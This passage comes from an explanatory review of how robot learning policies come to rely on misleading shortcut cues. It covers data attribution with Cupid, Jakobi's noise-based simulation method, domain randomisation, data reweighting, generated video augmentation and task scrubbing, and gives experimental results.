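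The readable controller depends on an accurate list of objects, which the researchers took from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would need another program to produce the list, and that program could make mistakes or leave out the cue that matters.

### Tracing behaviour to the training data

Cupid, a method for robots that learn by imitation, estimates how much each demonstration helped or harmed the trained policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, based it on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the model for every example would answer the same question but take far too long. The influence of an example z on a quantity f, such as the probability of an action, is approximately

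influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

∇f is the rate at which f changes with the model's weights, and ∇ℓ(z) is the rate at which the error on z changes with them. H is the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the weights would shift.

Cupid applies this to a robot in four steps:

1. Run the trained policy several times, and score each trial +1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. Estimate how strongly each demonstration influenced the probability of every action the robot took.
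3. Add up each demonstration's influence within a trial, multiply it by the trial's score, and average the results over all trials.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages and train the policy again.

Suppose a demonstration has a total influence of 2 on the actions in a successful trial and 5 on those in a failed one. Influence on the failed trial counts as negative, so the average is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5, and removing the demonstration should help.

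In the bookshelf experiment, a robot arm had to pull out a particular book. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull was enough. If another book lay on top of it, the robot had to pull vertically so that the other book did not fall. The researchers deliberately linked the type of pull to the background colour:

| Background | Book on top? | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | No | Horizontal | 60 |
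| White | Yes | Vertical | 20 |
| Dark | Yes | Vertical | 40 |

Each pull appeared in 60 demonstrations, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull. The researchers then tested the robot with a white background. It often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and it succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials.

Cupid identified demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background as the cause of the failures. The researchers used its ranking to remove half of the demonstrations, which left a more balanced set, and success rose to 84%. With 25 trials for each policy, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 16 to 64 percentage points.

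A rival method did worse because it relied on differences between successful and failed trials. Failures happened when there was a book on top, so the method attributed the failures to that book. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would have left even fewer examples of the vertical pull and strengthened the shortcut. Cupid avoided this mistake by identifying which demonstrations had led the robot to pull horizontally.

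*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents this approach as a way to interpret policies through their training data. But Cupid only ranks demonstrations, and a person still has to work out what the harmful ones have in common. In the bookshelf experiment, the researchers already knew what that was. They also kept the background white in every trial. Testing the robot with the same stacked books against a dark background would have shown more directly whether it relied on colour.

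Cupid can work even when every trial fails. In another experiment, a robot had learned to slide a bin under a shelf, and it failed every time after the researchers changed how the bin's weight was distributed. Cupid favoured demonstrations in which the robot picked the bin up first, and the success rate rose to at least 84%. But Cupid needs failures to trace, so the trials have to include situations in which the shortcut makes the robot fail.

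The rankings are also unreliable with too few trials. They settled after 25 to 50 trials in two simulated tasks, but a harder task needed 50 to 100. Calculating the influences takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the method doesn't account for how demonstrations interact with one another.

### Cues nobody thought of

Testers can separate or hide a cue only if they have thought of it, and the cues a robot uses may not occur to a person. Floreano and Urzelai argue that an evolved robot's wiring alone cannot explain its behaviour, because the behaviour also depends on the robot's surroundings. They propose studying robots with the methods that psychologists and ethologists use to find out what people and animals respond to.

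They particularly recommend psychophysics, which for more than 150 years has measured how responses depend on physical stimuli. An experimenter could, for example, dim the lamp in small steps and record how often the robot still drives to it. The results would show how bright the lamp must be to attract the robot, and what the robot does when the lamp is too dim. Cliff and colleagues' work partly supports the proposal, because although they explained their robots by studying the wiring, they also had to record the networks in action and take account of the arena.

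Even with a complete list of cues, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten cues that can each be present or absent give 1,024 kinds of room. Running 25 one-minute trials in each would take almost 18 days without a break. Removing one cue at a time requires only 11 kinds of room and less than five hours, but it can miss cues that substitute for one another.

An agent may also use different cues in different places, as the maze-solving network did. Suppose a robot follows the lamp in dim rooms and recognises the dock in bright ones. If half of the test rooms are dim, the combined results will look as if it chooses between the cues at random. Testers can discover the pattern only if they record the lighting and analyse dim and bright rooms separately.

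Results for one agent may not apply to another trained the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze efficiently. A random sample of 50 of these agents would have had about a one in ten chance of including it. Designers who retrain a robot therefore need to repeat the tests, even if they use the same data and method.

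## What makes agents rely less on shortcuts?

A shortcut survives because its cue is correlated with success during training, so the most direct remedy is to break that correlation. Evolutionary roboticists developed a general method for this in the 1990s, and robot-learning researchers still use a version of it.

### Jakobi's two conditions

Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, wanted to evolve controllers in fast, crude simulations and then run them on physical robots. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) starts from the premise that every simulation leaves some things out and models the rest inaccurately.

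The base set is the list of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designer models because the behaviour needs them, which might include how the infrared sensors respond to a wall and how the wheels respond to motor commands. A simulation also has what Jakobi calls implementation aspects, features with no basis in reality that exist only because the program has to produce some value. Suppose the designer knows only that a real camera pixel reads between 0 and 13 when it faces a black wall. If the program always returns 7, the range belongs to the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect. A controller that responds only to 7 will fail on the robot.

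Jakobi argues that a controller will transfer to the robot if it depends only on the base set and keeps working when the simulation models the base set slightly inaccurately. This is almost true by definition, since such a controller ignores everything false in the simulation and tolerates the remaining errors. The harder problem is making evolution produce controllers that meet both conditions.

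Jakobi's solution is to vary the simulation at random from trial to trial. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, and the program gives every implementation aspect a new random value at the start of each trial. A controller that depends on such an aspect does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to a controller that ignores it. The program also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the designer thinks the model is wrong, because no reliable controller evolves when the variation is too large.

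Adding noise within each trial is not enough to prevent shortcuts. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues had added more noise than real sensors produce, at the same level in every trial. Individual readings were unpredictable, but the noise was always present, so controllers evolved that used it. These controllers failed badly on the physical robot.

### A memory task and a triangle

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to remember which side the light was on so that it could turn that way at the junction.

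The simulation contained two straight corridors instead of a maze. Once the robot had travelled far enough along the first, the program moved it into the middle of the second, facing a wall. This put a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze has an opening, so the program randomised the infrared readings from that stretch of wall. It also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 cm, the first corridor's length, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section. To cover errors in the base set, it varied the wheel speeds and the distance at which the infrared sensors began to respond.

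Evolution took about four hours on a workstation, and would have taken more than 17 months of driving on a physical robot. Jakobi then loaded a typical controller onto a real Khepera, and it succeeded in all 60 trials. Twenty of these took place in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The other task, which Harvey and colleagues had used, was to choose between a triangle and a rectangle. Their controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely when the laboratory added lamps that flashed at different frequencies.

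Jakobi's simulation assumed very little about what the camera would record under the flashing lamps. A pixel on the black wall had a value between 0 and 13, and a pixel on white paper had a value of 14 or 15. In each trial, the values within these ranges changed over time, changed as the robot turned, or stayed constant. Pixels on the floor or ceiling could take any value, which made them useless as cues. Under these lamps, a typical evolved controller reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials when the triangle was on the right and 97 of 100 when it was on the left.

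The transfer was impressive, but the experiments give less evidence about what caused it. Jakobi reports physical tests of only one controller for each task, and reports no controllers evolved in the same simulations without the random variation. The improvement over the earlier triangle controllers could also come from a change in network type. Jakobi switched types because the earlier one repeatedly failed to evolve reliable behaviour in the randomised simulation. A rule that has to work under every variation can be much harder to find.

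### Domain randomisation

Robot-learning researchers call this kind of variation domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train networks that locate objects on a table from a single camera image. The training images all came from a simulator, with random lights, camera positions and distracting objects, and deliberately unrealistic textures. Because an object's colour changed from image to image, the network had to rely on shape and size. On real photographs, the networks located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

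*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as an average error. Let x be what matters to the task, e what does not, o(x,e) the resulting image, y the right answer and ℓ the error on one image. Training minimises

L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x,e), y)]

where each E is an average over random draws. The program draws e independently of x, so if the right answer does not depend on e, the network gains nothing by using e to predict it. In the lamp example, this means putting the lamp in a random place in every training room.

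He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, review how randomisation spread from images to physics. By randomising mass, friction and delays in simulation, researchers trained robots to push objects and a robotic hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. For the cube, the software automatically widened the ranges of these values as the policy improved. Randomisation was not enough for one four-legged robot, whose developers first had to improve their model of its motors. It can also make a policy too cautious. For instance, a robot trained to walk on surfaces from ice to rubber might walk slowly on all of them.

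The largest recent test separates the features that designers usually randomise together. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, then ran more than 10,000 trials on physical robots. The table averages the results over the five tasks.

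| Feature randomised in simulation | Success on the physical robot (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.9 |
| Background | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 20.8 |
| Table height | 26.6 |
| All five | 37.8 |

Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance. Tobin and colleagues had kept the table height fixed, so their networks could have relied on it without penalty in training. But higher success does not prove that a policy relies less on shortcuts, because a policy trained at one table height may simply lack the skill to reach objects at another. Jin and colleagues did not use cue-conflict tests to distinguish a lack of skill from reliance on a shortcut.

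They also found that changing the background at every simulation step, rather than once per demonstration, raised success on the physical robot by 2 to 13 percentage points. This seems to contradict Jakobi's advice to vary things between trials, but the difference is probably due to the training method. An imitation-trained policy learns from individual images, so changing the background at every step gives it thousands of backgrounds instead of 100. Jakobi was warning about noise whose level never changed, which controllers could learn to exploit.

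Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulation helped almost as much as randomising all five features. It raised average success on the physical robot from 5.6% to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%. Reinforcement learning may help because a policy learning by trial and error gets into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

### Must the designer know the shortcut in advance?

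Urzelai and Floreano object that noise and varied environments help only if the designer knows in advance what will make the controller fail, since the designer has to choose which noise and environments to use. In their own experiment, an engineer could have randomised the lamp, the switch and the robot's starting position and still produced a robot that got stuck against dark walls. They preferred controllers that keep adapting during use.

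With Jakobi's method, the designer lists the interactions the controller may use and can then make everything else in the simulation unreliable, without having to list the cues that might mislead the controller. Jakobi's *Running Across the Reality Gap* applied this to an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. It is very difficult to predict what happens when the robot's legs collide or its belly drags on the ground, but neither happens when it walks properly, so the simulation had to be accurate only for proper walking. The evolved controllers worked on the physical robot.

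This is a good reply for a small simulation, where a programmer has written every feature. Even there, Jakobi concedes that the hardest part is finding the implementation aspects, because most are side effects of the modelling. It may also be hard to ensure that the random versions share nothing that a controller can exploit.

The reply does not cover the repainted walls. A Khepera that uses infrared to avoid walls needs its infrared readings, so they belong to the base set. A designer following Jakobi would vary them by the estimated error of the model, perhaps 20% for white walls. In the earlier simplified model, a dark wall returns 75% less light than a white one at the same distance, which is far outside that range. The designer has to anticipate dark walls to choose a wide enough range, as Urzelai and Floreano said.

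Modern practice also depends on such knowledge. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the physical system before randomizing it, so that the random versions cover real conditions. *Physical AI* (2026) advises them to identify the cause of a reality gap before changing anything, because different causes need different remedies. Software that widens the ranges automatically can help engineers decide how much to vary a feature, but they still have to choose which features to vary.

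With Jakobi's approach, the designer therefore does not need to guess which shortcut the controller will find, but still needs to know what the task depends on and how much those things will vary in use.

### More varied and rebalanced data

Designers have less control over recorded demonstrations than over a simulation, but they can choose what to record. In a study described by He and Xu, success in new places depended on the number of different environments and objects in the data. Extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Four people who prioritized variety collected enough data in an afternoon to reach about 90% success in new environments.

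Designers can also change the weight given to each part of the training data. ReMix, which learns these weights for the Open X-Embodiment collection, beat equal weighting by more than 40% and expert-chosen weights by more than 20%. Including a few exceptions to a misleading pattern can help too, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Designers can also remove demonstrations, and Cupid can identify which ones.

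Reweighting works only if the training data includes some cases where the shortcut fails. In the lamp example, two of the 100 training rooms have the lamp away from the dock. If each of those rooms counts 49 times, the lamp rule's score falls from 98% to 50%, while recognising the dock still scores about 95%. If the lamp had stood at the dock in every room, no weighting could have lowered the lamp rule's score.

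Generative models can now alter recorded demonstrations to create the missing examples in which a shortcut fails. Tong and colleagues edit the first frame of a robot video, changing features such as the background or lighting. A video model then applies the new appearance to the whole recording from every camera, using the outlines in the original video to preserve the robot's movements. The policy trains on the same actions in many settings, so the setting no longer predicts the action.

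Adding as many altered videos as possible is not the best policy, because they contain errors. Tong and colleagues choose the proportion before training. A pre-trained network converts the images into numerical features, and they find the direction in which these features vary most. They then calculate

signal-to-noise ratio = |mean| / standard deviation

along that direction, and choose the mixture with the highest ratio before a sharp drop.

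The signal-to-noise ratio was only a rough guide. It pointed to equal amounts of real and altered data, which scored 56 on a measure that rewards accurate predictions in changed scenes and penalises lost accuracy in familiar ones. Using twice as much altered data as real data scored 60, three times as much scored 37, and four times as much scored 54. Going from four to five times as much more than doubled the signal-to-noise ratio, but the score fell to 42.

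The results on physical robots were much clearer. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after adding the altered videos, with 20 trials per figure.

| Policy and task | Familiar scene | New lighting | New distractors | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, picking up a toy | 40 → 70 | 35 → 70 | 30 → 65 | 5 → 85 | 5 → 85 |
| π0, folding clothes | 60 → 80 | 50 → 80 | 45 → 75 | 10 → 85 | 10 → 85 |
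| Diffusion Policy, picking up a toy | 55 → 70 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 85 | 0 → 85 |

The gains were largest for backgrounds and textures, where the original policies had almost always failed. But these tests compared the chosen mixture only with real data alone, so they are good evidence that altering the videos helps but do not show that the method of choosing the proportion made a difference.

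### Removing an input

If a policy relies on a misleading input, the designer can remove that input. Masking the dashboard made the driving policy of de Haan and colleagues respond to the road instead of the brake light. Removal works even if the cue accompanied success in every training example, a case where reweighting fails.

Removing an input that an agent uses as a shortcut may also remove information it needs for another task. Masking a car's dashboard also hides the speedometer. A policy that receives only the current image cannot copy its own past actions from earlier images, but in *Pong* it also cannot tell which way the ball is moving. Randomising an object's colour causes a similar problem, because a network that has learned to ignore colour cannot find "the red cup".

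Gerigk and colleagues raise this objection to permanent removal and cite a method, AC-VLA, that removes the wrist camera's images only while the gripper is closed. This keeps the close-up view for grasping, but the designer still has to know when the input is useful and when it is likely to mislead.

### Objectives that demand a stable rule

Training can also penalise unwanted behaviour directly, as it did for the language-model agent's unnecessary tool calls. A more general approach is to change the objective so that a rule scores well only if it works across several environments.

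Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, divides a predictor into two parts. The first part, Φ, extracts features from the input, and the second, w, turns them into a prediction. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, training solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every e

The condition requires the best way to use the features to be the same in every environment. Suppose the lamp stands at the dock in 98% of the rooms in one building and 80% in another. If Φ extracts the lamp's position, the best w gives the lamp's location a 98% probability of being the dock in the first building and 80% in the second. No single w is best in both, so the method rejects the lamp. A feature based on the dock's shape meets the condition if it is equally reliable in both buildings.

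The method cannot detect the shortcut if the lamp is equally reliable in both buildings. The designer therefore needs environments in which the misleading cue's reliability varies, so the objection about foreknowledge applies here too. A large network can also satisfy the condition by memorising the training data. If its error is zero in every environment, no other w could do better in any of them, whichever features the network uses.

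The method has a further problem with agents. A brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes, on any road and with any driver, so its relation to braking is stable across all the recordings. The method would therefore keep the light as a cue, although it becomes useless once the policy has to decide when to brake. He and Xu caution more generally that theories of transfer for ordinary prediction give no guarantee for robots, because a robot's errors change what it observes next.

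Worst-group training divides the data into groups and minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over g of E[ℓ(θ) | g]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, g for a group and ℓ for the error on one example. The lamp is at the dock in one group of rooms and elsewhere in the other. The lamp rule always fails in the second group, while recognising the dock succeeds about 95% of the time in both. The objective depends on the worst group, so it favours recognising the dock.

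But someone has to label the groups. The smaller group also contains only two rooms, so a large network could memorise the routes in those two and follow the lamp in the other 98. This is one reason why worst-group training needs regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting individual examples too closely. Tong and colleagues cite evidence that the method may be insufficient without it.

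The worst-case principle has worked better for weighting whole datasets, as in ReMix. Researchers have also applied it to simulated robots, for example by training them on the variations where they score lowest or by adding an opponent that pushes them off balance. He and Xu judge that such caution is worthwhile when the conditions of use are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but that otherwise it lowers performance unnecessarily.

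### Making the instruction the easier cue

Gerigk and colleagues developed task scrubbing for robots that take written instructions but tend to infer the task from the camera image. The method is meant to make it harder for the policy to rely on visual cues, without removing those cues.

During training, they attach a small classifier to the part of the policy that processes images. The classifier tries to identify the task from the image features alone, while the image-processing part learns to make this harder. The loss is

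L = L_action + w L_task

where L_action is the error in the robot's movements, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the intervention. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce L_task, but it reverses the sign of the adjustment before passing it to the image-processing part, which therefore changes to increase the classifier's error.

The features always retain some information about the task, and a new classifier could still identify the task from them after training. Gerigk and colleagues argue that the features keep changing during training, so the rest of the policy cannot easily learn to depend on them. The instruction stays the same, which makes it an easier cue to use.

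They tested this on the simulated tasks in which each instruction had its own camera viewpoint. The table gives each policy's results in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Crossed tests pair an instruction with the other task's viewpoint.

| Policy | Success in crossed tests | Shortcut rate | Success with familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
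| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

The average for π0.5 combines training runs with very different results. Scrubbing succeeded in two runs, but in the third the policy still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. In a different simulator, where the cue was background colour, scrubbing again reduced π0.5's shortcut rate, from 100% to 39%, but its success with familiar pairings fell from 97% to 57%.

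The method also worked on a physical robot. The SmolVLA variant that had followed the cup's colour and the blue towel in every crossed test succeeded in all of them after scrubbing. Each result on the physical robot comes from a single training run.

Gerigk and colleagues also penalised the policy for attending to the image. This made the instruction dominate one of their internal measurements, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed tests and succeeded in only 3%. Reducing a policy's attention to a cue does not necessarily reduce the cue's influence on its actions.

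Scrubbing requires less prior knowledge than randomisation because the designer doesn't need to know whether the misleading cue is the viewpoint, the background or the colour of a cup. The designer only needs to know that the instruction should determine the task, much as Jakobi's designer specifies what a controller may use. However, Gerigk and colleagues chose w separately for each policy and simulator, partly by checking success in crossed tests. Without a crossed test, there would be no reliable way to set w, although the values from the viewpoint experiment also worked on the physical robot. The method also needs task labels, and they tested it only with pairs of tasks.

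### The next shortcut

Suppressing one shortcut can lead the learner to another. Suppose the dock stands at the middle of the longest wall in 96 of the 100 training rooms. If the designers randomise the lamp, the lamp rule fails, but "go to the middle of the longest wall" scores 96%, still slightly better than the 95% for recognising the dock. Training would now favour the wall rule, and the robot still would not be looking for the dock. If the dock is at the middle of the longest wall in half of the later rooms, success in use rises from 30% to 50%, and the designers might wrongly think they had nearly solved the problem.

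Once the easy cue stops working, the network starts learning from other cues again, but it may learn the next easiest one before the intended one. Gradient starvation makes this more likely.

A remedy can also create a new cue, as the constant noise in Jakobi's earlier simulations did. Tong and colleagues warn that flaws in generated videos can introduce new misleading correlations. For example, if only one task's altered videos have blurred edges, a policy could learn to recognize that task by the blur. They also cite evidence that some adversarial training methods make image classifiers more sensitive to backgrounds.

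Repeating the test that revealed the original shortcut would not detect its replacement. In the example, moving the lamp would no longer affect the robot, so the designers would also have to move the dock away from the longest wall. The scrubbed π0 policy no longer followed the viewpoint, but it succeeded in only 48% of crossed tests, compared with 69% of tests with familiar pairings. It may have lacked the skill to do the task from the other viewpoint, or it may have relied on another cue that the crossed tests did not separate from the instruction.
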